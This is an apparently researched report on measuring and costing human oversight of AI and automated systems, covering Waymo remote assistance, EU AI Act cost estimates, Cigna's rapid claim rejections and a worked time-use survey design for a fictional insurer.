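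Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests in such an emergency. It can now mark an area as having no power, so that the cars need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an alert. These measures change how much on-call time the service needs but have little effect on active time on a normal day.

### How many vehicles one person can oversee

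Researchers who study people controlling several robots approach staffing from the other direction, and ask how many machines one person can handle. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich call this number fan-out and estimate it as

systems per person ≈ (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

If a car runs for 58 minutes between two-minute interventions, the formula gives 58 ÷ 2 + 1, or 30 cars per person. The person helps one car while the other 29 drive, and each car needs help just as the person becomes free.

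Sixty such cars would produce the 60 requests an hour in the queueing example. Two people could oversee them according to the fan-out formula, but keeping the waits short took five, with 12 cars each. The formula is too optimistic because it doesn't account for two cars needing help at once. Later work by Mary Cummings and others on drones corrects for this by adding waiting time to the time each intervention takes. If every car in the example also waited two minutes for attention, the estimate would fall from 30 cars per person to 58 ÷ 4 + 1, or about 15.

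Part of that delay is mental, because an operator who has just guided one car past a fallen tree needs a moment to understand where the next one is. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to control automated vehicles remotely at road works, lists the burden of switching between vehicles among the open problems. It also cites the related question of how many extra operators a fleet needs while one vehicle has somebody's full attention.

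Nobody can calculate Waymo's fan-out from public data, but the formula sets a minimum for how long the cars must run without help. For one assistant to support 43 cars, each would have to run unaided for at least 42 times as long as an intervention takes, or 21 minutes if an intervention takes 30 seconds. The cars may well run much longer than that.

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University report that estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can oversee range from two to 12. They attribute the range to studies that mix watching vehicles with helping them, because the result then depends on how long the help takes. Their own experiment tested only watching. According to the Assembly committee's summary, people performed best with five vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage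 and mistook normal driving for a fault. Coventry University quotes Birrell as saying that five vehicles keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

That number appeared in the debate over the California bill, which for a time would have required one assistant for every five passenger vehicles. An earlier version would have required one for every three, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. If the one-to-five rule applied to Waymo's whole fleet around the clock, Waymo would need 600 people on duty and 100,800 staffed hours a week, over eight times as many as in February. Active hours would hardly change, because the cars would not request any more help. The Coventry result gives little support for such a rule, since it concerns people who watch vehicles continuously, which Waymo's assistants don't do.

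By July the bill no longer included the ratio. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) instead lists a duty to have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. No team could guarantee a literally immediate response when requests arrive at random, but companies could staff for a standard such as "95 percent within 30 seconds". The state already requires them to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

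The law that passed in September takes effect in July 2028. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), it requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, and to report how quickly local technicians reach an incident. The state will publish statistics from these reports. The summary doesn't mention a staffing ratio or the time remote assistants spend helping cars.

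### When waiting counts as work

Parents' on-call time is hard to classify because it overlaps with activities like cooking or watching television. A remote assistant's on-call time is easier to classify because the employer rules out most other activities. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Aurora limits irrelevant conversation. An assistant waiting under these conditions can't write letters as the insurance clerk does, so all of the waiting time counts as oversight.

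The United States Supreme Court took a similar view of waiting in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a case about packing-plant employees who stayed in or near the plant's fire hall several nights a week in case of an alarm. It distinguished a person "engaged to wait", who is working, from one who "waited to be engaged", who is not. Under federal regulations, a firefighter who plays checkers between alarms is working, but employees on call at home who only have to leave word where they can be reached usually are not. The practical test is whether employees can use the time effectively for their own purposes.

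The European Union's Court of Justice has decided in a series of cases when on-call time counts as work under the EU's limits on working hours. In *SIMAP* (2000) and *Jaeger* (2003), it held that doctors on call at their workplace were working the whole time, even if they could sleep there. *Matzak* (2018) extended this to a Belgian volunteer firefighter who waited at home but had to reach the station within eight minutes. A Dublin firefighter lost a similar case in 2021, although he had at most ten minutes to reach his station. He could skip a quarter of the call-outs and was free to work as a taxi driver while on standby, which suggested that the duty did not restrict him much.

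Under the test the court set out in 2021, standby counts in full as working time if it "very significantly" limits what people can do with their time. Judges consider how long people have to respond and how often calls usually come. Waymo's assistants would easily meet the test because they are at a workplace, but its network of experts might not. For someone overseeing an AI agent from home, having two minutes to respond would suggest that standby is work, while having two hours would suggest that it is rest. Being able to respond from anywhere by phone would weaken the case for counting it as work, even with the two-minute limit.

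European law has no category between working time and rest. That makes sense for a rule that protects sleep, but it is too coarse for a survey, which could record the response time and let analysts decide later what counts as working time. These rulings also don't set pay. The court has accepted that employers may pay less for waiting than for acting, so a standby hour can count in full towards the legal limit on hours and still earn a fraction of the normal wage.

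The International Conference of Labour Statisticians set the official rule for counting "hours actually worked" in a 2008 resolution. These hours include waiting for customers as part of the job, and on-call duty at the workplace whether or not the employer pays for it. They also include short rests but not meal breaks. Whether on-call duty at home counts depends on how much it restricts the person's movements and other activities. By this standard, nearly all of Waymo's 11,760 hours are hours worked.

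The resolution also separates "direct hours", which people spend producing goods or services, from "related hours", which include waiting and being on call. This is close to the division between active oversight and on-call time, so a survey of AI oversight could adopt it. However, national labour surveys normally publish only total hours.

### Watching for trouble and waiting for a request

An uneventful hour on duty may feel very different to someone watching a screen for signs of trouble than to someone waiting for an alarm.

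Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, are the classic evidence on how well people keep watch. Radar operators seemed to miss submarines late in their shifts, so Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. People who rested every other half hour did not get worse.

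Psychologists once assumed that people's attention declined during monitoring work because the work was easy and boring. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed later experiments and argued that such work is demanding. People rated the mental workload as high and felt more stressed at the end than at the start. The tasks were artificial, and work in a control room is more varied. But if the finding carries over even partly, an hour of watching shouldn't count as rest, and the fourth hour of a shift provides less protection than the first even though it costs the same.

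Assistance on request spares people most of this. The car signals clearly when it needs help, so the assistant does not have to look for faint signs of trouble during hours of normal driving. Signals from the vehicle may also help people who do watch. Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by remote operators.

The arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty, it sends no request, and nobody is watching. Low active time could therefore mean either that the software is good or that it fails to detect its mistakes. A request doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Markey's staff cite a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with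 its stop sign out. The assistant was answering a request, so the time would count as active oversight.

A survey should therefore ask people on duty whether they were watching for problems or waiting for an alert, and how long they had gone without a break. The answers would matter for any AI agent that runs for hours, because a clerk who has to read its progress continuously is doing the same kind of task as Mackworth's observers.

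## Human review required by law: cost estimates and very fast approvals

Waymo decides how many remote assistants to put on duty, but from December 2027 the law will require organisations in the European Union that use AI for certain sensitive purposes to assign people to oversee it. The law doesn't set a number of hours. Officials estimated beforehand what the overseers' time would cost, and their figure works out to about four hours a week per system. In the United States, reporters have cited how little time an insurer's doctors spent on the claims they rejected as evidence that the doctors hardly reviewed them.

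### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The rest are used for sensitive tasks listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications and deciding who receives public benefits. The insurance clerk's agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not routinely matching invoices to claims.

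The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that builds the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

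The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can organise its own staff as it chooses, so it could assign one person full-time or ten people for a few minutes each.

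Neither article requires anyone to record how long oversight takes. The closest rule is in Article 12, which requires the logs of remote identification systems to include the start and end of each use and the names of the people who verified the results. Such a log might show that two officers confirmed a match during a 20-minute session, but not how long either of them looked at it.

Technical standards could still require time to be recorded. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but no published standard is known to require time records. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, also promised guidelines on deployers' duties.

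The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment passed in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to delays in standards and national authorities, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". That judgement was not based on hours spent on oversight, since the duty to provide it had not begun.

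### The Commission's estimate

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that users of a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight. The figure came from a study by outside consultants, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Standard Cost Model, a method that Dutch officials developed to measure the cost of paperwork and that many European governments have adopted. In its simplest form, the calculation is

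cost = (minutes per action ÷ 60) × hourly rate × actions a year × number of firms.

If 1,000 firms must fill in a form twice a year, and each form takes 30 minutes of an employee's time at €32 an hour, the firms together spend €32,000 a year on it. Analysts then add outside expenses, such as software or legal advice. They usually don't time anyone doing the work. The consultants took their time estimates from a German government table that lists standard times for activities such as checking data or holding a meeting, at three levels of difficulty. The times are for a "normally efficient business", so the estimate excludes any extra time a firm takes because it is badly organised.

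For human oversight, the consultants arrived at €7,764 per system:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an experienced data scientist's time | | €6,400 |
| Work involved in hiring | 10 hours × €32 | €320 |
| Work involved in upgrading software | 9 hours × €32 | €288 |
| Staff training | 8 hours × €32 | €256 |
| New software | | €500 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

At €32 an hour, the Commission's range of €5,000 to €8,000 would pay for 156 to 250 hours a year, or three to five hours a week. But the table shows that only part of the money is for overseeing the system. The data scientist's €6,400 pays for exactly 200 hours of oversight, which is a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year, or just under four hours a week. The other 27 hours are for preparation.

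The proposal doesn't explain the lower end of the range, which may allow for oversight that firms would provide anyway. The consultants expected such existing good practice to cut the cost of complying with the whole Act by an average of 36 percent by 2025. Taking 36 percent off €7,764 leaves about €4,970.

### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of a tenth of a job was an assumption. The consultants admitted that oversight did not fit their standard tables, because they did not know how many systems lacked enough oversight, what kind would count as meaningful, or whether systems would have to be redesigned. They asked companies to comment on the estimates, but they don't report observing anyone overseeing an AI system.

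The companies objected mainly to the hourly wage of €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at one workshop also thought it too low for AI specialists. The consultants kept it, replying that the critics worked in richer countries. At €60 an hour, the same 227 hours of work plus the software would cost about €14,100. These hours, like the unpaid hours in a satellite account, can be priced very differently. But an overseer need not be a data scientist. If a benefits officer checks the decisions, the relevant wage is that officer's.

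A more serious problem is that the estimate doesn't depend on how much the system does. Two hundred hours is 720,000 seconds, which the overseer has to spread over all the decisions in a year:

| Decisions a year | Time for each decision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds |
| 100,000 | 7 seconds |
| 600,000 | 1.2 seconds |

A reviewer may be able to read a job application properly in twelve minutes, but not in seven seconds. For a busy system, the estimate makes sense only if the overseer reads a sample or deals with a few difficult cases. It also doesn't cover constant supervision, because keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 8,760 staffed hours a year, nearly 44 times the estimate.

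The consultants scaled costs by the value of the AI, not by the number of organisations using it. They treated every €170,000 of AI as one unit with a fixed cost. In one of their examples, a developer sells a system to three companies for €50,000 each. Together those sales are less than one unit, so the method allows the three companies about 176 hours of oversight between them, or 59 hours each. This works for a cost such as technical documentation, which the developer prepares once, but not for oversight, because each company needs somebody to watch its own copy.

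The discount for existing good practice is also a poor guide to oversight. The consultants based it on how much data each industry uses, because they expected data-heavy industries to be better prepared for regulation. In their figures for 2020, IT firms avoid 50 percent of the cost and health care avoids only 7 percent. But hospitals have long had doctors check test results and pharmacists check prescriptions. A discount for oversight should depend on how much checking people already do, which is the difference between gross and net oversight.

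The total that readers were most likely to see leaves out oversight. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, but this covers the companies that supply AI, not the organisations that use it. The consultants' higher forecast for the AI market, and their assumption that a tenth of systems are high-risk, imply about 39,000 high-risk units. At €7,764 each, oversight would add around €300 million a year before any discount and take nearly eight million hours of overseers' time.

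No known official measurement of these hours has replaced the estimate. The Commission's cost analysis for the amendment it proposed in 2025 built "in many cases" on the original assessment. The cost of complying can't be measured until the duties start, but organisations that already use such systems could record how much time they now spend on oversight. The delay to December 2027 gives them longer to do so. Without that baseline, it will be hard to tell how much oversight the law added.

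### Burden hours in the United States

The United States government makes similar estimates for its own forms. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, a federal agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people must first estimate the "burden", which includes the time they will spend reading instructions, gathering information and keeping records. The basic calculation is

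burden hours = number of respondents × responses a year × hours per response.

A form that 20,000 people complete twice a year, taking 15 minutes each time, has a burden of 10,000 hours a year. The agency must publish this estimate for comment and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Approval lasts at most three years, so the agency must review the estimate to keep using the form, whereas the Commission's figure for oversight has no expiry date.

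American agencies may leave out work that people would do anyway in the normal course of business. The European discount uses the same idea but applies one percentage to a whole industry, while American agencies have to show that the work is customary for each form.

Many burden estimates are guesses too. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that agencies could improve their estimates by consulting the public more. The Internal Revenue Service does better than most, because it surveys taxpayers about the time and money they spent on their returns and uses the answers in a statistical model. For 2023 it estimated that an individual return took 13 hours on average. The survey answers are subject to errors of memory, but they come from people who have done the work.

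The American system would still leave out most AI oversight, because it counts only the work of providing information. If an agency required insurers to report each year on how their doctors review automated decisions, the system would count the hours spent writing the report as burden, but not the hours spent reviewing the decisions.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compared the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis, and flagged the claim if the pair was not on a list of acceptable ones. A company doctor then signed off the rejections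 in batches.

The reporters took their figures from internal company documents. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds, whereas at the average rate it would take a minute.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests by automatically approving correctly coded claims. The company argued that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, and patients can appeal. Cigna also said the system only matches codes and involves no AI. Even if so, the case is relevant to AI oversight because a doctor was approving decisions that software had prepared.

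The reply about care is only partly convincing. A patient whose claim is rejected has already had the test, but may have to pay for it and may hesitate to have another. The point about automatic approval is stronger, because the 1.2-second figure covers only rejections and so doesn't show how quickly or fairly Cigna handled claims overall.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the suit and let the rest continue. One surviving argument was that the patients' insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that a doctor who signed off the software's result had not made one. The judge was ruling only on whether the patients could pursue their claims and had to assume that their account was true, so the ruling did not establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds or broke the law.

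### When a fast review is a bad sign

How long a review should take depends on what the reviewer has to decide. Suppose an insurer never pays for a certain vitamin test unless the patient has one of ten conditions, and 50 claims list none of them. A doctor can settle all 50 with one careful look if the task is to confirm that the rule is medically sound. But to decide whether a particular patient needed the test, the doctor has to read about that patient. People read silently at about 240 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies, so a doctor could read about five words in 1.2 seconds.

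An approval made in less time than it takes to read the necessary documents is strong evidence that no real review took place. The evidence is stronger still if the logs show that the reviewer never opened them. A long review time proves much less, because even attentive people can check the wrong things. The programmers who tested an AI agent's code did this and missed its defects.

Review times can also vary widely around an average. If a doctor spends 0.2 seconds on each of 99 claims and 100 seconds on one, the average is about 1.2 seconds. In Cigna's case, that pattern would mean that about 3,000 of the 300,000 claims got a proper look. This would be a better use of the doctor's time than glancing at every claim equally, provided the doctor picked the right claims, but it would not help patients whose claims were among the other 297,000. A record of the time spent on each claim could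 show whether anything like this happened, but the reporters' average cannot.

Approving simple cases in batches can be perfectly reasonable. Say an AI system checks 1,000 small expense claims against their receipts and recommends paying them all. A manager reads a random 60, at two minutes each, and approves the rest with one click. That is two hours of work, or 7 seconds per claim. If 5 percent of the claims were wrong, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be

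0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6 percent.

The manager would therefore almost certainly notice that something was wrong. With a sample of 20, the average would be 2.4 seconds per claim and the chance of noticing nothing would rise to 36 percent. The size of the sample is a better guide to the quality of this review than the seconds per claim.

Sampling suits the expense claims because the manager wants to know whether the system works, and a few wrong payments do little harm. It suits rejections less well, because a low error rate in the rest of the batch does not help somebody who has wrongly lost a benefit. That is a reason to require a person to review each rejection separately while letting software approve simple claims on its own, as Cigna said PxDx did.

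European courts can already consider whether a review was real. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about people that a computer makes alone. European regulators wrote in guidelines that a company cannot avoid this restriction by adding a token human, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the law to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app, and found that the company's staff had played little more than a symbolic part. A very short review time would be useful evidence in such a case, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each decision would still fail the test if they had no power to change it.

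### How people could get round a minimum time

One possible response to the 1.2-second review is a legal minimum review time. If each of Cigna's 300,000 rejections had required at least a minute, the doctors would have spent at least 5,000 hours on them instead of 100, which is two months' full-time work for about 15 people. The company might have hired them, or decided that some of the cheaper claims were not worth contesting.

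A minimum review time is also easy to evade. A doctor could open 20 claims in separate windows, wait a minute and then sign them all. Each record would show a full minute of review, although the doctor had spent about three seconds per claim. An inspector could catch this by counting each minute of the doctor's time only once, as METR did when people wrote to several agents in the same ten minutes. But a doctor with a single claim open could still wait out the minute without reading it, as clinicians can with the Swedish AI scribe's review period.

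Even honest reviewers might do worse work under a minimum review time. Suppose a doctor has eight hours to review 400 simple claims and 80 difficult ones. If the simple ones take ten seconds each, the doctor has a little over five minutes for each difficult one. With a one-minute minimum, every claim would meet the legal standard, but the simple ones would take up 400 of the day's 480 minutes. That would leave only one minute for each of the difficult claims, which need the most attention.

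Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, even if an insurer uses AI in the process, but it sets no minimum review time. A regulator could test whether these professionals actually review the claims by checking which records they opened before rejecting one and by having a second doctor decide a random sample again without seeing the first decision. The regulator could also use very short review times to choose which reviewers to examine first, though this works best if there is no fixed threshold that reviewers can simply wait out.

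## A time-use survey of AI oversight worked through for one deployment

To measure how much time its staff spend overseeing an AI system, an insurer could use methods that researchers have tested on doctors, stockroom workers and parents. Nobody is known to have combined these methods for this purpose. The survey below illustrates how to combine them for an agent that matches invoices to claims. The insurer, its ten clerks and all their hours are fictional.

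### Whom to survey and what to record

It would be better to sample deployments than people. A deployment is one AI system doing one job in one organisation, and the survey would cover everyone who works with it. National time-use surveys sample people, but a sample of the whole population would rarely include two people who oversee the same system, so it couldn't show how they share the work.

The agent's log lists the user accounts that start it, answer it or open its output, so it omits an accountant who finds a wrong match a month later and fixes it by hand. The researchers could ask each person on the list who handles the agent's work after them, then ask those people the same question, until no new names come up. Suppose they find eleven people at the insurer this way: the ten clerks and a technician who covers nights and weekends.

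Everyone uses the same short list of activities:

| Activity | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Telling the agent which claims to work on | Oversight, but listed separately |
| Watching | Reading the agent's progress as it runs | Active oversight |
| Answering | Replying when the agent asks a question | Active oversight |
| Checking | Comparing a match with the invoice | Active oversight |
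| Correcting | Fixing a wrong match or stopping the agent | Active oversight |
| Checking a colleague's work | Reviewing a match that a person made | Not AI oversight |
| Other work | Writing letters | On-call time if the agent is running and the clerk could step in |

The survey has a code for checking a colleague's work because the insurer will need it to estimate net oversight. Instructing the AI has its own row because some readers will want to leave it out, since people have to brief colleagues too.

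### A diary with an on-call column

Each clerk keeps a light diary on two of the five working days, which the researchers choose at random. The clerk marks the main activity in ten-minute slots, and in a separate column marks when the agent was running and they could have stepped in within two minutes. Part of a morning might look like this:

| Time | Main activity | Could have stepped in |
|---|---|---|
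| 9:00–9:10 | Instructing | No, not yet running |
| 9:10–9:40 | Other work (letters) | Yes |
| 9:40–9:50 | Checking | Yes |
| 9:50–10:20 | Other work (meeting) | No |
| 10:20–10:40 | Other work (letters) | Yes |
| 10:40–11:00 | Other work (letters) | No, finished |

The clerk has 10 minutes of active oversight and 50 minutes of on-call time. The 10 minutes of checking count only as active, although the clerk was also on call then, so no minute counts twice.

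The on-call column needs its own start and end times. In some diary designs, a secondary activity has to last as long as the main one. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of someone who snacks for 15 minutes during five hours of work, which the diary records as either five hours of snacking or none. Similarly, a clerk who wrote letters from 10:20 to 11:00 while on call for an agent that stopped at 10:40 would have to record being on call for the full 40 minutes or not at all.

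A separate column can also record things people don't think of as activities. In the British data from 2023, adults listed "using a computer" as a main or secondary activity for 28 minutes a day, but the device column showed them using a tablet or desktop for 200 minutes. People often leave optional columns blank in paper diaries, so Sullivan's team recommend online diaries that people cannot submit until they have filled in every column. The team's version takes about 26 minutes to complete for a full day, and one that covered only working hours should be quicker.

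Such a diary is less reliable for fine detail than for broad totals. Gershuny, Harms and colleagues (2017), in *CAPTURE24*, compared the diaries of 131 volunteers with pictures taken every 20 to 30 seconds by cameras they wore on the same day. Time in the main job averaged 179 minutes in the diaries and 183 in the pictures, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two figures for each person. For other work-related activities, the averages were 8.5 and 15.3 minutes, and the correlation was 0.35. The diaries sometimes omitted activities shorter than five minutes.

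The test treated a person's main job as a single activity, so it gives little evidence of how well people would divide that job into checking, answering and letters. It also made the diaries look somewhat more accurate than they otherwise would have, because nearly three-quarters of the volunteers had been to university, and they all went through their images with an interviewer, whose notes helped the coder decide what the images showed. A diary of oversight would probably record the length of the clerk's day accurately but make some errors in the short tasks within it.

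### Prompts at random moments

In experience sampling, a phone or computer prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing. If a clerk is checking the agent's work at a quarter of those moments, checking takes up about a quarter of the clerk's time.

van Hassel, van der Velden and colleagues (2018), in *SMS text messaging to measure working time*, used this method with 1,051 Dutch general practitioners (GPs). For a week, the system picked a random moment in every three-hour period, including at night, and sent a text asking what the doctor was doing. The doctor answered with a code for direct patient work, indirect patient work, other work or no work. Each working moment stood for three hours, so 13 of them meant a 39-hour week. Twice a day the system also asked whether the doctor expected to work in the next 12 hours, and it sent no questions if the answer was no.

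Participating doctors replied to 94 percent of the messages, but only 17 percent of those invited by letter took part, and the busiest may well have declined. This problem is easier to avoid in a single workplace, where the employer can let everybody answer during paid hours.

The clerk has to say what they are doing at each sampled moment, because an observer could hardly tell whether a clerk at a screen was reading the agent's output or a letter. Observers can do the sampling when tasks look different. In *Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards*, observers scanned a barcode for each nurse's current task about every ten minutes.

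Prompts are most useful for on-call time, because people forget waiting more than almost anything else they do. McElwee, Cresswell and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time*, had observers follow seven stockroom managers at health facilities in Senegal. At the end of each day the managers filled in a timesheet, with the observer still there to help. They had spent 36 percent of their time waiting for clients, but reported 5 percent. Their timesheets were much more accurate about how they had divided their productive time between tasks. McElwee and colleagues advise researchers who use timesheets to compare them with observation in a pilot first, and to correct the results accordingly.

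Asking about the present moment removes most memory errors, but people can still misjudge what they are doing. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Physical Activity* compared people's phone reports of exercise over a week with motion sensor readings. The correlation for moderate to vigorous exercise was weak, at 0.31, though standard questionnaires did worse, at 0.17 and 0.20. People should find it easier to report whether they are reading an agent's output than how vigorously they are moving.

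Precision depends on the number of prompts. With a text every three hours, an estimate of the average GP's working week based on one doctor could be off by about 21 hours in either direction (van Hassel, van der Velden and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing the precision of a time-sampling-based study among GPs*). With 50 doctors, the margin fell to about 3 hours. A one-hour margin required 300 doctors with a text every three hours, or 100 with a text every hour.

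The insurer surveys all ten clerks, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of moments. One prompt an hour gives 400 prompts over a week of 400 working hours. If 90 of them (22.5 percent) catch a clerk in active oversight, the estimate is 90 hours, with a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 400) × 400 hours = 16 hours.

Four weeks of prompts would halve the margin to about 8 hours. Answering the prompts would take the team a little over an hour a week in total, at ten seconds a reply.

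Random prompts can't show how long a check lasted or what came before it, so they can supplement the diary but not replace it. They could also change the result, because a message that mentions the agent may remind the clerk to look at it. Clerks should therefore report what they were doing just before the prompt arrived. The insurer can check its logs to see whether clerks open the agent's window more often just after a prompt than at other times.

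### Correcting the diary with logs

*Tracking time in a digital world*, by Sullivan, Gershuny and Lamote de Grignon Perez, suggests combining diaries with data from apps or wearable sensors. A small study has already used software to measure errors in reported working time. In *Assessing Physicians' Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, Wang and Lin (2021) had 18 physicians install an app that recorded their work hours automatically, and compared its record with the hours the physicians reported for each of the previous two weeks.

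At the insurer, the log would add oversight time missing from the diary. Suppose a clerk's diary shows 3 hours 20 minutes of active oversight over two days. The log shows that the clerk also answered the agent 24 times, for about 40 seconds each, in slots the clerk had marked as letters. These answers add 16 minutes, for a total of 3 hours 36 minutes. Multiplying by two and a half to cover a five-day week gives 9 hours.

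The same diary shows 5 hours 20 minutes on call, but the log shows that the agent had already finished for 32 of those minutes. The corrected figure is 4 hours 48 minutes, or 12 hours over the week. An on-call minute counts only if the log shows the agent running and the clerk says they could have stepped in. Both sources are needed because the agent was running during the meeting, when the clerk could not have stepped in, and the diary includes time after the agent had finished.

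Researchers should not use the log to remove time from the diaries, because a clerk may be reading during a gap in the log. If the prompts indicate much less checking than the diaries do, that is better evidence than a gap that clerks are exaggerating.

The technician can note each call-out when it happens, and the times can be checked against the log, so no observer is needed. *Pragmatic considerations and approaches for measuring staff time as an implementation cost* points out that direct observation is especially hard to justify for rare events, because observers spend long periods with nothing to record.

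### Privacy and changed behaviour

Clerks have good reason to worry about a survey that could show them approving matches they hadn't read. The earlier studies included some protections for participants. The Dutch researchers identified doctors by code numbers. Volunteers in the camera study could review their images alone and delete any without giving a reason. The insurer could protect clerks by having an outside body collect the diaries and give managers only the totals for the deployment.

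With 40 prompts each, the estimate for one clerk would be 9 hours, give or take about 5, which is nearly useless for judging that clerk. But totals don't protect the technician, because the figure for hours outside office time describes only one person. The researchers would have to combine data from several weeks with different people on duty, or publish that figure only with the technician's consent. No survey design can stop an employer from reading logs it already has, so staff would need a separate promise about those, ideally in writing and with their representatives involved.

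People may also work differently when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Researchers disagree about whether self-reporting or observation makes this worse. *Balancing traditional activities and cognitive pharmaceutical services by community pharmacists*, which used smartphone prompts, argues that people who report on themselves feel less scrutinised than people with an observer beside them, though they may still give answers that make them look good. *How do we use the time?*, an observational study of psychiatric nurses, cites research in which staff accepted observers more readily than self-reporting, and suggests that people get used to an observer over a whole shift.

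The insurer can test whether the survey changes how clerks work, because its logs also cover ordinary weeks. If clerks normally open 60 percent of the agent's matches before approving them, but open 75 percent in the survey week, the survey has made them more careful and its figure for active hours is probably too high. Running the survey for a month might let the effect wear off.

### One week at the insurer

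After these corrections, each of the ten clerks has 9 hours of active oversight and 12 hours of other work during which they might have had to stop a running agent. The technician covers the 128 hours of the week outside office hours and is called out for 3 of them.

| Kind of time | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Active, clerks | 10 × 9 | 90 |
| Active, technician | Call-outs | 3 |
| On call during other work | 10 × 12 | 120 |
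| On call outside office time | 128 − 3 | 125 |

That makes 93 active hours and 245 on-call hours. To turn them into a single cost, somebody has to decide how much an on-call hour is worth compared with an active one. If that weight is *w* and an hour of staff time costs €40, then

cost = €40 × (93 + *w* × 245).

| Weight of an on-call hour | Hours counted | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | €3,720 |
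| A quarter | 154.25 | €6,170 |
| Full | 338 | €13,520 |

The choice of weight can add €9,800 to the estimated cost. The margin of error from a week of random prompts is only about €660, so collecting more data would do little to narrow down the cost.

No weight is correct for every purpose. Sullivan's team say only that a minute of secondary childcare may be worth "some fraction" of a minute of primary childcare. Giving on-call time no weight leaves out the technician's nights and weekends on call. Full weight is hard to defend for the clerks, because it counts as oversight 12 hours in which each of them was also writing letters. A weight of one quarter is a compromise that no evidence supports.

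The insurer could get a better estimate by using a separate weight for each kind of on-call time. The clerks' weight would depend on how much the agent distracts them. If they finish 10 percent fewer letters an hour when it is running, the insurer loses 12 hours of work on letters over the 120 hours, or €480. For the technician, the insurer could use the standby rate it pays, which at €5 an hour comes to €625 for 125 hours. The total for the week is then €4,825. These weights reflect what on-call time costs the employer and may greatly understate the burden on the technician, who couldn't go away for the weekend.

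Under Payne's rule for simultaneous work, the clerks' 120 hours may also count as at most 40 (the length of the office week) if one person could have watched all the running agents.

The cost of the 93 active hours also depends on how they are valued. They would cost €2,325 if the insurer could hire a reviewer at €25 an hour to do the same work in the same time, or €6,510 if they keep clerks from work worth €70 an hour.

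The insurer should publish active and on-call hours separately so that readers can apply their own weight. Readers can't recover the two figures from a combined total, which can also hide a large change in the work. Suppose that next year the agent runs for longer and needs less help. Active time falls from 93 hours to 63, and the clerks' on-call time doubles from 120 hours to 240. With on-call hours weighted at a quarter, the total is still 154.25 hours and the cost is still €6,170, even though active time has fallen by about a third.

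### The oversight a system receives and the oversight it needs

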